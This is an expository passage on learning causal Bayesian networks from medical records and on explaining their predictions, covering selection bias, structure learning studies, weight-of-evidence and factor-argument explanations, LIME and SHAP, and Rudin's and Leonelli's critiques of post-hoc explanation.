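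Hospital data contain only people who came to the hospital. Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, 10% have heart failure, 10% have kidney stones, and the two are unrelated. The hospital admits half of the people with only one condition, three-quarters of those with both, and a tenth of those with neither. Among admitted patients, 75 of the 525 with heart failure (14%) have kidney stones, compared with 450 of the 1,260 without heart failure (36%), so heart failure appears to protect against kidney stones.

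Admission is a collider here, and analysing only inpatients conditions on it, even if the graph has no node for admission. The correlation is about −0.21, strong enough for an algorithm to draw an edge using data from a few hundred patients. Including data from people outside the hospital would remove the problem. If those data are unavailable, the builders can at least add admission to the graph and ask which of their variables affect it.

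The same thing can happen when every patient in the data has the disease under study. For example, obesity and a family history of diabetes both raise the risk of diabetes in pregnancy, so the two can look negatively related in a data set that contains only women with that diagnosis.

### Chance edges and missing edges

A network of 30 variables has 435 pairs. If none of the variables were related, tests at the 5% level would still join about 22 of them. The PC algorithm's later rounds of tests remove some of these false edges, but they can also remove real ones, especially in small samples.

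A stricter threshold also reduces false edges. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which for 435 pairs gives about 0.01%. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 604,185 associations between features of patients' scans, reports and blood tests and the diseases they later developed. At the 5% level, chance alone would have produced about 30,000 findings. The corrected threshold left 4,463. Of these, 69% replicated in a separate group of patients and 74% at a second site. But the correction also removes real links that are weak. With 1,000 patients and 435 pairs, it roughly doubles the smallest correlation that passes, from 0.06 to 0.12.

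Larger samples can reduce the errors in a learned graph but may not eliminate them. *CasualSynth* (2026) applied the PC algorithm at the 5% level to data from ALARM, a patient-monitoring network with 46 edges. The learned graph had 12 false or missing edges with 1,000 cases and 9 with 10,000. The remaining errors were among the ventilation variables, some of which almost determine one another, and around outcomes with more parents than the algorithm could adjust for at once. *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI* (2026) tested five algorithms on simulated brain scans with a simple causal chain built in. All five found the true link, but half of the links returned by even the best two were false.

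Resampling is a common remedy for unstable edges. In *Bayesian Networks Analysis of Malocclusion Data*, Scutari, Auconi and colleagues (2017) studied 143 young patients whose lower teeth protruded. They drew 200 random resamples, learned a graph from each, and kept the arrows that appeared in more than 85% of the graphs. That threshold is much higher than the six graphs out of 11 in the Delhi study of COVID-19. But they chose 85% to get a sparse graph that was easy to interpret, so it does not mean that 85% of the arrows are right. If the records omitted infection, even the spurious edge between fever and CRP would appear in nearly all 200 graphs.

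### Measurements cut into categories

Most structure learning programs are designed for categorical data, so model builders divide measurements such as blood pressure into ranges. Even when a common cause is in the data, this can bring back a spurious edge between two of its effects.

Suppose an infection is mild in 100 patients and severe in another 100. Fever and a fast pulse each occur in 30% of the mild cases and 90% of the severe ones, and the two findings are independent at each level of severity. If the records say only "infected", the 200 patients form one group, in which 75% of those with a fever have a fast pulse, against 37.5% of those without. Adjusting for infection no longer removes the edge between the two findings, because a fever still indicates that the infection is probably severe.

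Finer categories reduce this problem but need more data. A variable with three parents needs eight numbers if every variable has two values, and 54 if each has three. A search that penalizes extra parameters, as BIC does, may then drop real arrows. Scutari and colleagues avoided categories for their facial measurements by assuming that all effects were linear. Most of their patients had only two sets of measurements, too few to reveal a curve.

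### A causal network for endometrial cancer

Endometrial cancer, a cancer of the lining of the womb, has spread to the lymph nodes in about 10% of patients at diagnosis. Doctors would like to know whether it has spread before they operate. In *Risk Assessment of Lymph Node Metastases in Endometrial Cancer Patients*, Zanga, Bernasconi and colleagues (2023) used the records of 763 women who had surgery at ten European hospitals to build a causal network that estimates this risk.

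The researchers first drew a reference graph from clinicians' knowledge and randomised trials, without using the patient data. They then learned a second graph from the records, with rules based on the order of events that barred arrows from anything after surgery to measurements taken before it. The records had many gaps, so for each random resample of patients, the program alternated between filling in missing values and searching for a better graph by hill climbing. An arrow's strength was the share of resamples in which it appeared, and the researchers left out weak arrows.

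The two graphs agreed on much about recurrence and survival but differed on the tumour markers. In the clinicians' graph, markers such as p53 and CA125 were closely related to lymph node metastases. In the learned graph, no marker had a direct link to metastases, and the tumour's grade before surgery was a common parent of the markers.

Zanga and colleagues then added the hospital as a variable, and the new graph had arrows from it to CA125, p53 and the tumour's grade after surgery. They point out that it would be nonsensical to conclude that a hospital causes a patient's CA125 level, and they took the arrows as signs of differences between the hospitals' patients or of tests that doctors had skipped for a reason. This is a useful check, because an arrow that cannot be causal reveals a bias that might also have produced more plausible arrows. The network still predicted metastases well, with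 an area under the curve of 0.883 (the chance that it ranks a patient with metastases above one without), so good predictions are weak evidence that the arrows are right.

The arrows in a graph can depend on what is assumed about missing data. Using the same patients, *The Impact of Missing Data on Causal Discovery* (Zanga, Bernasconi and colleagues, 2023) compared the assumption that the recorded data could explain why a value was missing with one that allowed the reason to depend on the missing value itself. Under the second assumption, CA125 and p53 became effects of metastases, as the physicians believed, and metastases no longer depended on the hospital. The second graph also fitted held-out patients better. A clinician who saw only one of the graphs could not have known that a different assumption about missing tests would change its arrows.

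Both graphs have an arrow from chemotherapy to metastases, which Zanga and colleagues interpret as the drugs' intended effect. The arrow probably points the wrong way, because these women had chemotherapy after surgery, and doctors choose that treatment partly because they have found metastases. The rules about time may have contributed to the mistake in the first study, which grouped metastases with late outcomes, after treatment. The second study exempted metastases from the rules, but the arrow still pointed the same way. If the network could use each patient's chemotherapy record in the accuracy test, the 0.883 would partly reflect a decision doctors made after finding the metastases.

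Expert constraints are a strong remedy for a misleading graph only if they are correct. In the master's thesis *Performance of causal learning algorithms under many variables*, Van der Veen (2026) tested seven algorithms on simulated data from nine known graphs. An accurate list of forbidden arrows improved the results more than anything else, while lists estimated from the data helped little and inconsistently.

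Small samples were another difficulty. The researchers later extended the work to 19 clinics in *Federated causal discovery with missing data in a multicentric study* (Zanga, Bernasconi and colleagues, 2025), where they also learned a graph from each clinic's data alone. One clinic's graph connected nearly every variable, while another's split into separate pieces, with survival linked to neither the tumour nor the treatment. For the graphs learned from all the clinics together, the researchers' measure of confidence in the edges was 60% to 80% on the data used for learning but 20% to 40% on held-out patients. They attribute the drop to the small held-out groups and treat the lower figure as a rough guide to the share of edges they would expect to learn correctly.

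### Twenty algorithms on one hospital's records

Zahoor, Constantinou and colleagues (2025), in *Causal insights into gestational diabetes mellitus*, ran 20 structure learning algorithms on the records of 1,808 women with diabetes in pregnancy at a maternity hospital in Cork. They compared each learned graph with a reference graph. The language model GPT-4 had generated the reference graph's arrows from the variable names, and the researchers had revised them using published studies and the judgement of two clinical specialists.

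The table gives some of the results. The second column counts differences from the reference graph. F1, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of learned arrows that are in the reference graph with the share of reference arrows that the algorithm found. The last column counts the unconnected pieces of each graph.

| Method | Differences | F1 | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiNGAM | 32.2 | 0.00 | 44 |
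| MMHC | 40.3 | 0.16 | 34 |
| PC-Stable | 43.2 | 0.02 | 33 |
| Hill climbing | 55.4 | 0.12 | 2 |
| Average of all 20 | 62.3 | 0.11 | 1 |
| GIES | 124.9 | 0.04 | 1 |

No algorithm scored above 0.16. If the two shares were equal, a score of 0.16 would mean about one learned arrow in six was in the reference graph. LiNGAM's graph had the fewest differences from the reference graph because it was nearly empty and so contained few false arrows, but it included none of the reference arrows. LiNGAM also assumes continuous measurements, and these data were categorical.

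These are not true error rates, because the reference graph may be wrong. Some real causes may also be undetectable in data where every woman has the disease. But the algorithms also disagreed with each other. The average graph kept any arrow found by at least four of the 20 algorithms, and contained 75 arrows among 62 variables. The two most frequent arrows, both unsurprising, were from the baby's abdominal circumference to its growth (found by 17 algorithms) and from smoking to the number of cigarettes a day (found by 16). Only ten found the arrow from birth weight to admission to neonatal intensive care.

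Some of Zahoor and colleagues' choices made the arrows harder to trust. Where an algorithm did not determine an arrow's direction, they chose one of the equivalent graphs at random. They coded missing values as a separate category, although some variables were missing for more than 70% of the women, so two tests could appear related because doctors tended to skip both. They also recorded the stage of pregnancy at delivery by trimester, which puts a baby born at 29 weeks in the same category as one born at 40. Adjusting for trimester therefore cannot separate the effect of low birth weight from that of being born early.

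The researchers then used the average graph to simulate interventions. It predicted that a low birth weight would raise the probability of pregnancy complications by 33 percentage points. But one of those complications, pre-eclampsia, starts before the birth and can restrict the baby's growth, so at least part of this association runs in the opposite direction. Only four algorithms had found the arrow from low birth weight to complications, and a rule about time order would have excluded it. The clinicians who took part still reported more confidence in their care strategies because the network quantified relationships like this one.

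## How can a Bayesian network explain one patient's prediction?

A clinician may accept every arrow and number in a Bayesian network and still not see why it gives her patient a particular risk. *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* (Suermondt and Cooper, 1993) suggests that users mostly ask for an explanation when a result surprises them. A user may be surprised because there are too many findings to combine in her head, because the findings conflict, because she doesn't see how a finding bears on the disease, or because she disagrees with the people who built the network. A list of the most influential findings helps with the first two problems. For the other two, she needs to see the path through the network from the findings to the disease.

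### Weights of evidence

The simplest explanation shows how much each finding changes the odds of the disease. The odds are the probability that the patient has the disease divided by the probability that she doesn't. In the lung cancer network, 1.16% of all patients have cancer, which gives odds of 0.0118. Among smokers, 3.2% have cancer, which gives odds of 0.0331, so smoking multiplies the odds by about 2.8. A positive X-ray occurs in 90% of patients with cancer and 20% of those without, so it multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.20, or 4.5.

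For a smoker with a positive X-ray, the odds of cancer are 0.0118 × 2.8 × 4.5, or about 0.149, which is a probability of 13%. Multiplying the factors gives the exact answer here because smoking and the X-ray are conditionally independent given cancer, so the X-ray's factor of 4.5 is the same for smokers and non-smokers.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The statistician I. J. Good called the logarithm of such a factor the weight of evidence, which Lacave and Díez give in their 2002 review of explanation methods as

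W(disease : finding) = log [P(finding | disease) / P(finding | no disease)]

A positive weight counts towards the disease and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose the smoker with the positive X-ray is not short of breath, which is true of 35% of patients with cancer and 70% of those without. Using natural logarithms, her balance sheet is:

| Finding | Odds multiplied by | Weight | Probability of cancer so far |
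|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 1.2% |
| Smoker | 2.8 | +1.03 | 3.2% |
| Positive X-ray | 4.5 | +1.50 | 13% |
| Not short of breath | 0.5 | −0.69 | 6.9% |

A doctor can check this with a pocket calculator. GLADYS, a system developed in Glasgow in the 1980s to diagnose indigestion, gave a similar table of findings for and against its conclusion. PATHFINDER, the lymph node network, used the same measure to compare two diseases. For each possible result of a test, it drew a bar showing how strongly that result would favour one disease over the other.

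### When findings interact

The balance sheet stops working when the effect of one finding depends on another. In the lung cancer network, a finding of high pollution multiplies a non-smoker's odds of cancer by about 7.0 but a smoker's by only 1.6. If the doctor doesn't know whether the patient smokes, the factor is 2.5. Multiplying the starting odds by both 2.5 and the factor of 2.8 for smoking would give a smoker with high exposure a 7.7% chance of cancer, but the probability in the network's table is 5%.

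She could get the right total by recalculating each factor given the findings already entered. If she enters smoking first, it gets a factor of 2.8 and pollution gets 1.6. If she enters pollution first, it gets 2.5 and smoking gets 1.8. Both orders lead to 5%, but each finding looks more important when she enters it first. Lacave and Díez point out this weakness in a graphical balance sheet that David Madigan and colleagues designed in the 1990s.

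Two quick ways to measure a finding's impact do not depend on the order in which findings are entered. One is to enter the finding on its own and see how far the probability moves from its starting value. The other is to enter everything known about the patient, then remove that one finding and see how far the probability moves. Each can miss an important finding, as in the earlier example, where either a gallstone or hepatitis always causes jaundice and nothing else does.

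Suppose a jaundiced patient tests positive for hepatitis, and the doctor wants to know about gallstones. Adding the hepatitis result alone doesn't change the probability of a gallstone. But combined with the patient's other findings, it lowers that probability from 53% to 10%. Removing the result from the full set of findings would reveal this effect.

Suppose the doctor knows that a patient has both diseases and uses the network to predict jaundice. The probability is 100%, and it stays at 100% if she removes either disease from the evidence. Measured this way, each disease has an impact of zero, although together they raised the probability from 19% to 100%. Adding each disease on its own would show that either one is enough to raise it to 100%.

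Removing findings in groups as well as singly would solve this second problem, but 20 findings can form more than a million groups.

### INSITE and its successors

INSITE, the program that Suermondt and Cooper tested, measured a finding's impact by removing it and comparing the probabilities before and after. It made the comparison with cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. When there was time, it also considered groups of findings. The user decided how large a change had to be to matter.

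INSITE then looked for the chains of reasoning that linked the influential findings to the disease. It listed the paths between them and discarded any path containing a variable whose probability had hardly changed, since little evidence could be passing through it. It also removed arrows to see how much the result depended on them. It highlighted the chains that agreed with the overall result, shaded those that conflicted with it, and gave a written account in a separate window. Lacave and Díez consider its main weakness to be computing time, which grows exponentially with the number of nodes and arrows.

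Later programs saved time by computing less. BANTER, a teaching program for medical students, measured the effect of each finding separately. It rated each path by the smallest change in any variable along it and showed the strongest paths, choosing the shorter of two equally strong ones. But because it considered findings one at a time, it would have left out the hepatitis result in the jaundiced patient.

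Max Henrion and Marek Druzdzel proposed replacing the numbers with signs, because people usually explain their reasoning in words such as "more likely". An arrow is positive if the cause makes the effect more likely and negative if the cause makes it less likely, and the program multiplies the signs along each path. This is easy to follow, but when a positive path and a negative path reach the same variable, the result is often "unknown", which doesn't help a doctor whose findings conflict.

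### Three levels of detail

A doctor in an emergency department has no time to set thresholds or wait for a search through groups of findings. *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that needs no input from the user and presents its explanation in three levels, so she can stop reading when she has seen enough. It extends an earlier version from *A Progressive Explanation of Inference in 'Hybrid' Bayesian Networks* (Kyrimi and Marsh, 2016). A hybrid network can contain continuous measurements as well as categories.

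The first level lists the significant findings. The program removes each finding in turn and measures the change in the target, the variable the doctor wants to predict, by the Hellinger distance. For two sets of probabilities p and q, this is

H(p, q) = √[½ × Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²]

The distance runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to changes near certainty. A rise from 90% to 91% is a distance of 0.012, while a rise from 50% to 51% is a distance of 0.007. Unlike cross-entropy, it is defined even when one of the probabilities is zero.

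The program first sets the cut-off at the change that would move the target halfway back to its value before any findings. If fewer than half of the findings pass, it lowers the cut-off step by step until at least half do. It then classes a finding as supporting the prediction if removing it moves the target in the same direction as removing all the findings would, and as conflicting if the target moves the other way.

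Kyrimi and colleagues illustrate the cut-off with six unnamed findings that together raise a probability from 9.7% to 20%. Halfway back is just under 15%, and three of the six findings pass:

| Finding | Probability without it | Effect | Passes the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11% | supports | yes |
| 3 | 27% | conflicts | yes |
| 6 | 26% | conflicts | yes |
| 2 | 15% | supports | no |
| 1 | 19% | supports | no |
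| 5 | 21% | conflicts | no |

The doctor would see one reason for the higher risk and two against it, although the risk has doubled. The list would leave out Finding 2, which raises the probability from 15% to 20% but falls just short of the cut-off. Every number behind the list is correct, but the list would mislead her about the balance of the evidence.

The second level shows the unobserved variables through which the findings affect the target. To find them quickly, the program uses the target's Markov blanket, which consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once these are known, no other variable helps to predict the target. The blanket of a gallstone, for example, includes hepatitis, because hepatitis can also cause jaundice. The program keeps only the unobserved members of the blanket that lie on an open path from a significant finding to the target.

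The third level repeats the analysis of support and conflict for each of those intermediate variables.

With the Markov blanket, the program doesn't have to search every path, but the explanation covers only the target's immediate neighbourhood. In a large network, a finding may be connected to the target through a long chain of variables, and this method would show only the last link. Kyrimi and colleagues suggest adding another level that covers the blankets of the variables in the first blanket, which would also make the explanation longer.

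### A trauma patient with an 11% risk

Kyrimi and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network that predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, within ten minutes of an injured patient's arrival at hospital. One patient has a risk of 11%, which the program reports as a 14% increase over the average trauma patient. The increase must be relative, since a rise of 14 percentage points would imply a negative average risk, so the average risk is about 9.7%.

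The network has 11 variables in the Markov blanket of coagulopathy. Two of them are already known, the patient's age and the fluids given before hospital. Seven others, including death and a group of blood tests, are not on an open path from the findings. That leaves two intermediate variables, the severity of the tissue injury and perfusion, the supply of oxygen to the tissues. With the relative increases converted to baselines, the output is:

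| Level | Output |
|---|---|
| 1. Significant findings | Supporting the higher risk: at least 500 ml of fluids before hospital, a coma score of 5, blood in the chest, a high-energy injury. Not supporting it: systolic blood pressure of 168, no long bone fracture, lactate of 0.9 |
| 2. Intermediate variables | Normal perfusion: 95%, against about 75% for the average patient. Severe tissue injury: 49%, against about 15% |
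| 3. Effects on the intermediate variables | Normal perfusion: blood pressure, lactate and the absence of a fracture support it; blood in the chest does not. Severe injury: the coma score, blood in the chest, the high-energy injury and the absence of a fracture "partially support" it |

The second level shows that this patient is probably much more badly injured than most, but that his tissues are still getting enough oxygen. These two findings nearly cancel out in the prediction, so a doctor who saw only the 11% might think he was an ordinary trauma patient. A doctor who had also seen the second level would have reason to expect the risk to rise if his blood pressure fell, which she could not have known from the 11% alone.

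The program's "Very important" label, which it gives to the fluids, the coma score and the blood in the chest, is harder to justify. A finding gets this label if removing it would change the risk by more than removing all the findings together. In this patient, some findings raise the risk and others lower it, so together they change it by only about 1.3 percentage points, and a modest effect is enough for the label. The same effect might not be enough in a patient whose findings all raised the risk or all lowered it.

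The third level also lists the absence of a long bone fracture as a reason to expect a severe injury, which most doctors would find odd. Injury severity has more than two categories in this network, and "partially" means that removing the finding moves the probabilities of some categories in the expected direction and others in the opposite direction. The output doesn't show which probabilities moved in which direction, so the doctor would have to inspect them herself.

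### Factor arguments

The three-level method names the variables that evidence passes through, but it does not trace each route from a finding to the target. Researchers working on legal evidence had developed support graphs for a similar purpose. These redraw part of the network as a series of inferences from all the evidence to the conclusion. Sevilla (2021), in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, objected that these graphs do not separate the effect of each premise when several lead to one conclusion. He proposed factor arguments instead, and Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024) developed them further in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*.

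A factor argument is a route, or a group of routes, along which evidence travels from the findings to the target. The name comes from "factor", a general term for a table such as a conditional probability table. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Find every path from a finding to the target that does not visit any variable twice.
2. Follow each path from table to table, estimating how the evidence changes the odds of each variable on the way.
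3. Check whether the paths act independently. If their separate effects, multiplied together, come close to their joint effect, keep them apart. Otherwise, combine them into one argument.
4. Rank the arguments by how much they change the log odds of the target, and keep the strongest few.
5. Turn each argument into sentences.

The third step deals with interactions. In an example from Sevilla and colleagues, an outcome occurs only when two causes are both present, and each is present half the time. The outcome has a probability of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Either cause alone raises the probability to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 3. Treating their effects as independent would multiply the odds by 9 and give 75%, but the outcome is certain when both causes are present. The algorithm therefore presents them as one argument.

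The sentences come from templates. The program writes "causes" for a step along an arrow and "is evidence that" for a step against one. It adds "strongly" if the step changes the log odds by more than 1, "moderately" above 0.5 and "weakly" above 0.1.

The main example is ASIA, Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's chest clinic network. A patient has an abnormal X-ray but does not have tuberculosis, and the doctor wants to know whether she has lung cancer. The X-ray is strong evidence that she has either tuberculosis or cancer. Because she doesn't have tuberculosis, this is strong evidence of cancer. Together, the two steps favour cancer by about 20 to 1, before accounting for how rare cancer is. If she also has bronchitis, that adds a weaker argument for cancer, because bronchitis suggests that she smokes and smoking causes lung cancer.

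In the ASIA network, the absence of tuberculosis does not affect the probability of lung cancer until the doctor knows the X-ray result, so a program that added findings one at a time would have left it out. General methods such as SHAP rank a model's inputs by importance but do not show the paths through which those inputs affect the prediction. Sevilla notes that SHAP could identify bronchitis as important for predicting breathlessness, but could not compare its direct effect with the indirect link through smoking and lung cancer.

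The explanation only approximates the network's calculation, and Sevilla and colleagues call the formula for each step "purely heuristic". In the lung cancer network, the formula gives the X-ray its correct factor of 4.5 but gives smoking 1.6 instead of 2.8, because it treats high and low pollution as equally common, and likewise smokers and non-smokers. The text would therefore call smoking's effect weak, although the true effect is just large enough to count as strong on the program's scale.

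Sevilla and colleagues tested the method on seven networks of 5 to 37 variables, with 200 random questions for each. Probabilities rebuilt from the arguments differed from the network's own by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, depending on the network. The rebuilt probabilities were usually in the right order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.92, but the method tended to overstate the strength of arguments. In Sevilla's earlier test on ALARM, the anaesthesia network, the average error was 8.6 percentage points, compared with 22.4 when he ignored the findings. But measured in log odds, the median error was no smaller than when he ignored the findings. This matters most for rare diseases, where a small error in percentage points can make the estimated risk several times too high or too low.

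### Too many paths

With an exact algorithm, every step from a Bayesian network's probability tables to its prediction is correct and can be inspected. But in a large network, evidence reaches the target variable by so many paths that nobody could follow them all. Sevilla notes that each node and parameter has a clear meaning, but still finds that "large networks are daunting".

One example uses 19 findings about a patient in the ALARM network to explain whether she has a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. Finishing the search required limiting the length of the paths and combining no more than three at a time. The explanation then gives the top two arguments. In another ALARM example, a single argument based on four readings takes seven sentences to explain. Sevilla and colleagues recommend their current algorithm only for networks of around 20 variables, and many medical networks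 are larger.

Any explanation short enough to read must therefore be selective, and the programmer decides how to measure impact, where to set the cut-off and how many paths to show. Two programs could give a doctor different reasons for the same prediction even if both calculated correctly. For the jaundiced patient, one would present the hepatitis result as decisive and the other would leave it out.

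*Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks* (Butz, 2024) leaves part of the selection to the doctor. She can make a claim, and the program uses rules drawn from the network to support or contradict it. Elvira, a Spanish program for building and explaining networks, lets her change a finding and compare the results side by side. For the smoker with a positive X-ray, she could change the X-ray result to negative and see the probability of cancer fall from 13% to 0.4%.

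## Can a black box be made transparent by explaining it afterwards?

Even a selective explanation of a Bayesian network comes from tables that a doctor can look up, but a random forest or a neural network has no such tables. Researchers have therefore written separate programs that run the model on altered versions of a patient's data and estimate how much each finding contributed to the prediction. The best known, LIME and SHAP, both list findings with weights for and against, much like the balance sheet for the smoker with a positive X-ray.

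### LIME: a simple model near one patient

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier. It has four steps:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of the patient's record, each with a random selection of findings left out.
2. Run the black box on every copy.
3. Weight each copy by how closely it resembles the real patient.
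4. Fit a linear model to the black box's weighted outputs, using no more than a set number of findings, such as ten.

The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. If the black box diagnoses a patient with flu, the coefficients might show that sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

LIME assumes that a straight line can follow a curve over a short distance. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the black box's predictions curve sharply even close to the patient, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They tested LIME on simple classifiers of book and DVD reviews, where they already knew which words each classifier relied on, and it found more than 90% of those words.

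### SHAP: an average over every order

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. As described in the previous section, a finding's apparent effect depends on when the doctor enters it. SHAP addresses this by averaging the effect over every possible order of entry (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*).

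Suppose a black box has learned the four cancer risks in the lung cancer network. A patient smokes and has high exposure to pollution, so it predicts a 5% risk, against an average of 1.16%. In percentage points, the calculation is:

| Order | Added by smoking | Added by pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking first | 1.16 to 3.20: +2.04 | 3.20 to 5.00: +1.80 |
| Pollution first | 2.90 to 5.00: +2.10 | 1.16 to 2.90: +1.74 |
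| Average (the SHAP value) | +2.07 | +1.77 |

The two SHAP values add up to 3.84, which is the whole difference between this patient's risk and the average. For M inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only additive way to assign contributions that meets three conditions: the contributions sum to the prediction, a missing input contributes zero, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes to give that input a larger effect.

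Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so most programs estimate the values by sampling. But for random forests and other collections of decision trees, a method called TreeSHAP finds exact values quickly.

### Different reasons for the same prediction

Even exact values depend on how the method handles an unknown input, since most models cannot run without a value for every input. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) describes the two options in TreeSHAP. The path-dependent version follows both branches wherever a tree splits on the missing input, and weights them by the share of training patients who went each way. The interventional version fills in the missing input with values from a sample of other patients. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two versions give different results whenever inputs are correlated.

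The hypothetical ward with fever, CRP and infection shows how large the difference can be. Of the patients with both fever and raised CRP, 90% are infected. The figure is 20% for patients with only one of the two signs and 0.7% for those with neither. A decision tree could reach these four predictions by splitting on fever first or on CRP first, and every patient would get the same prediction from either tree. For a patient with both signs, the prediction is 70 points above the ward's average of 20%. TreeSHAP divides those points as follows:

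| Version | Tree | Fever | Raised CRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | splits on fever first | +49.9 | +20.1 |
| Path-dependent | splits on CRP first | +30.4 | +39.6 |
| Interventional | either | +38.5 | +31.5 |

With the path-dependent version, a doctor would conclude from one tree that fever was the main reason and from the other that CRP was, even though both trees make the same prediction for every patient. The interventional version avoids this because it uses only the predictions. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) also prefers the interventional version because it can use all the training data, not just the patients who reached a particular split. Its drawback is that it combines fever and CRP values regardless of how often they occur together.

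### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models that people can read, and that explaining a black box is a poor substitute. An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. If an explanation matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong for one patient in ten, and the doctor can't tell which patients those are.

An explanation can also match a black box's predictions but be wrong about how it makes them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a secret score for predicting rearrest, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a model that includes race could imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS never uses race.

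Some explanations leave out too much to be useful. In one of Rudin's examples, a heat map shows which parts of a photograph a neural network used to identify a husky. The same photograph's map for the label "transverse flute" looks almost identical, although there is no flute in the picture.

Black boxes also make it hard to account for information that the model lacks. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A doctor using a Bayesian network can see whether it has a node for something she has just noticed. Complicated models need more data entry too. COMPAS uses more than 130 items, so if clerks mistyped 1% of them, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error.

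None of this would settle the matter if readable models predicted much worse. Rudin expects that they usually don't, because limited data often allows many models to predict about equally well. If this set of good models, which she calls a Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably includes one that people can read. This is a conjecture, and the readable model may still be hard to find. Based on this conjecture, she proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require sellers of black boxes to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) states the stricter rule as a burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box, and predicts that few black boxes would meet it.

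Rudin's argument about the one patient in ten applies to LIME, which fits a second model, but not to exact SHAP values, which add up to the black box's own prediction for every patient. The COMPAS objection is harder to answer, because SHAP values as Lundberg and Lee define them can give credit to an input that the model ignores. If a model predicted infection from CRP alone, a patient with fever and raised CRP would have a risk 33 points above average, and SHAP would attribute about 8 of those points to fever because it is correlated with CRP. The interventional version of SHAP would attribute none to fever.

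### Leonelli's three objections

Leonelli's June 2026 paper repeats much of Rudin's criticism and organises it around what institutions need from an explanation. He objects that post-hoc explanations are unstable, give people nothing in the model itself to contest, and do not hold its reasoning to any standard.

Leonelli calls after-the-fact explanations unstable because two nearly identical cases can get very different explanations even when the prediction is the same. He attributes this to approximating a complex function with a simpler one. Exact SHAP values don't rely on that approximation, and a given version of SHAP always produces the same values for the same model and patient. But the values vary between models that predict about equally well. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) retrained several models of how goods are transported and compared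 the five most important inputs each time. The overlap between lists (the number of inputs on both divided by the number on either) averaged 0.76 for a random forest but only 0.38 for a neural network. Between different types of model it averaged 0.44, or about three shared inputs out of five, although their accuracy differed by less than four percentage points.

The same thing happens with clinical data. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) compared the models within one ensemble trained on the Framingham heart data. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the two most important predictors in one model but ranked at the bottom in some others. When many good models exist, as in Rudin's Rashomon set, their predictions can have many different explanations.

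Bayesian networks can be unstable too. The 20 algorithms applied to the Cork maternity records produced 20 different graphs. Even when the network is fixed, a selective explanation can be unstable, because a slight change in one finding can push another finding over the cut-off for inclusion while hardly altering the risk.

The two kinds of model differ more clearly on the objection about contesting a decision. Exact SHAP values are calculated from the model's own predictions by a formula, so Leonelli goes too far in saying that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation with no formal relationship to the model. But a doctor who thinks that fever should count for less than 49.9 points still has no entry in the forest to correct. She can ask the developers to drop fever and retrain the model, which may change everything else. In the lung cancer network,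 the radiologist could correct the disputed number herself, because it is in the tables even if an explanation leaves it out.

Leonelli's remaining objection is that a list of influential inputs does not show whether the reasoning agrees with medical knowledge or with any explicit rule. This is true even of exact SHAP values. If specialists draw a network's graph and check its tables, the network itself is an explicit version of the standard, whereas a network learned from records describes only what happened in those records. Leonelli makes this point about benefit claims, where a graph learned from past refusals may differ from the law that officials were supposed to apply. The same is true of a graph learned from a hospital's past treatment decisions.

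### Finding faults with an explanation

The best argument for post-hoc methods is that they have exposed serious faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

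Another example was a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of held-out messages but only 57% of web pages on the same subjects. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. People with no training in machine learning then improved the classifier by deleting words that seemed irrelevant.

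A neural network for chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable" on the images, which identifies the type of X-ray machine. Rudin similarly concedes that even an explained black box would have revealed this problem. In all of these cases the fault was easy to recognise because the input was absurd. An explanation helps less when the input is reasonable but its weight is wrong, since the doctor would need to know what the weight should be.

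### Turning a black box into a chart

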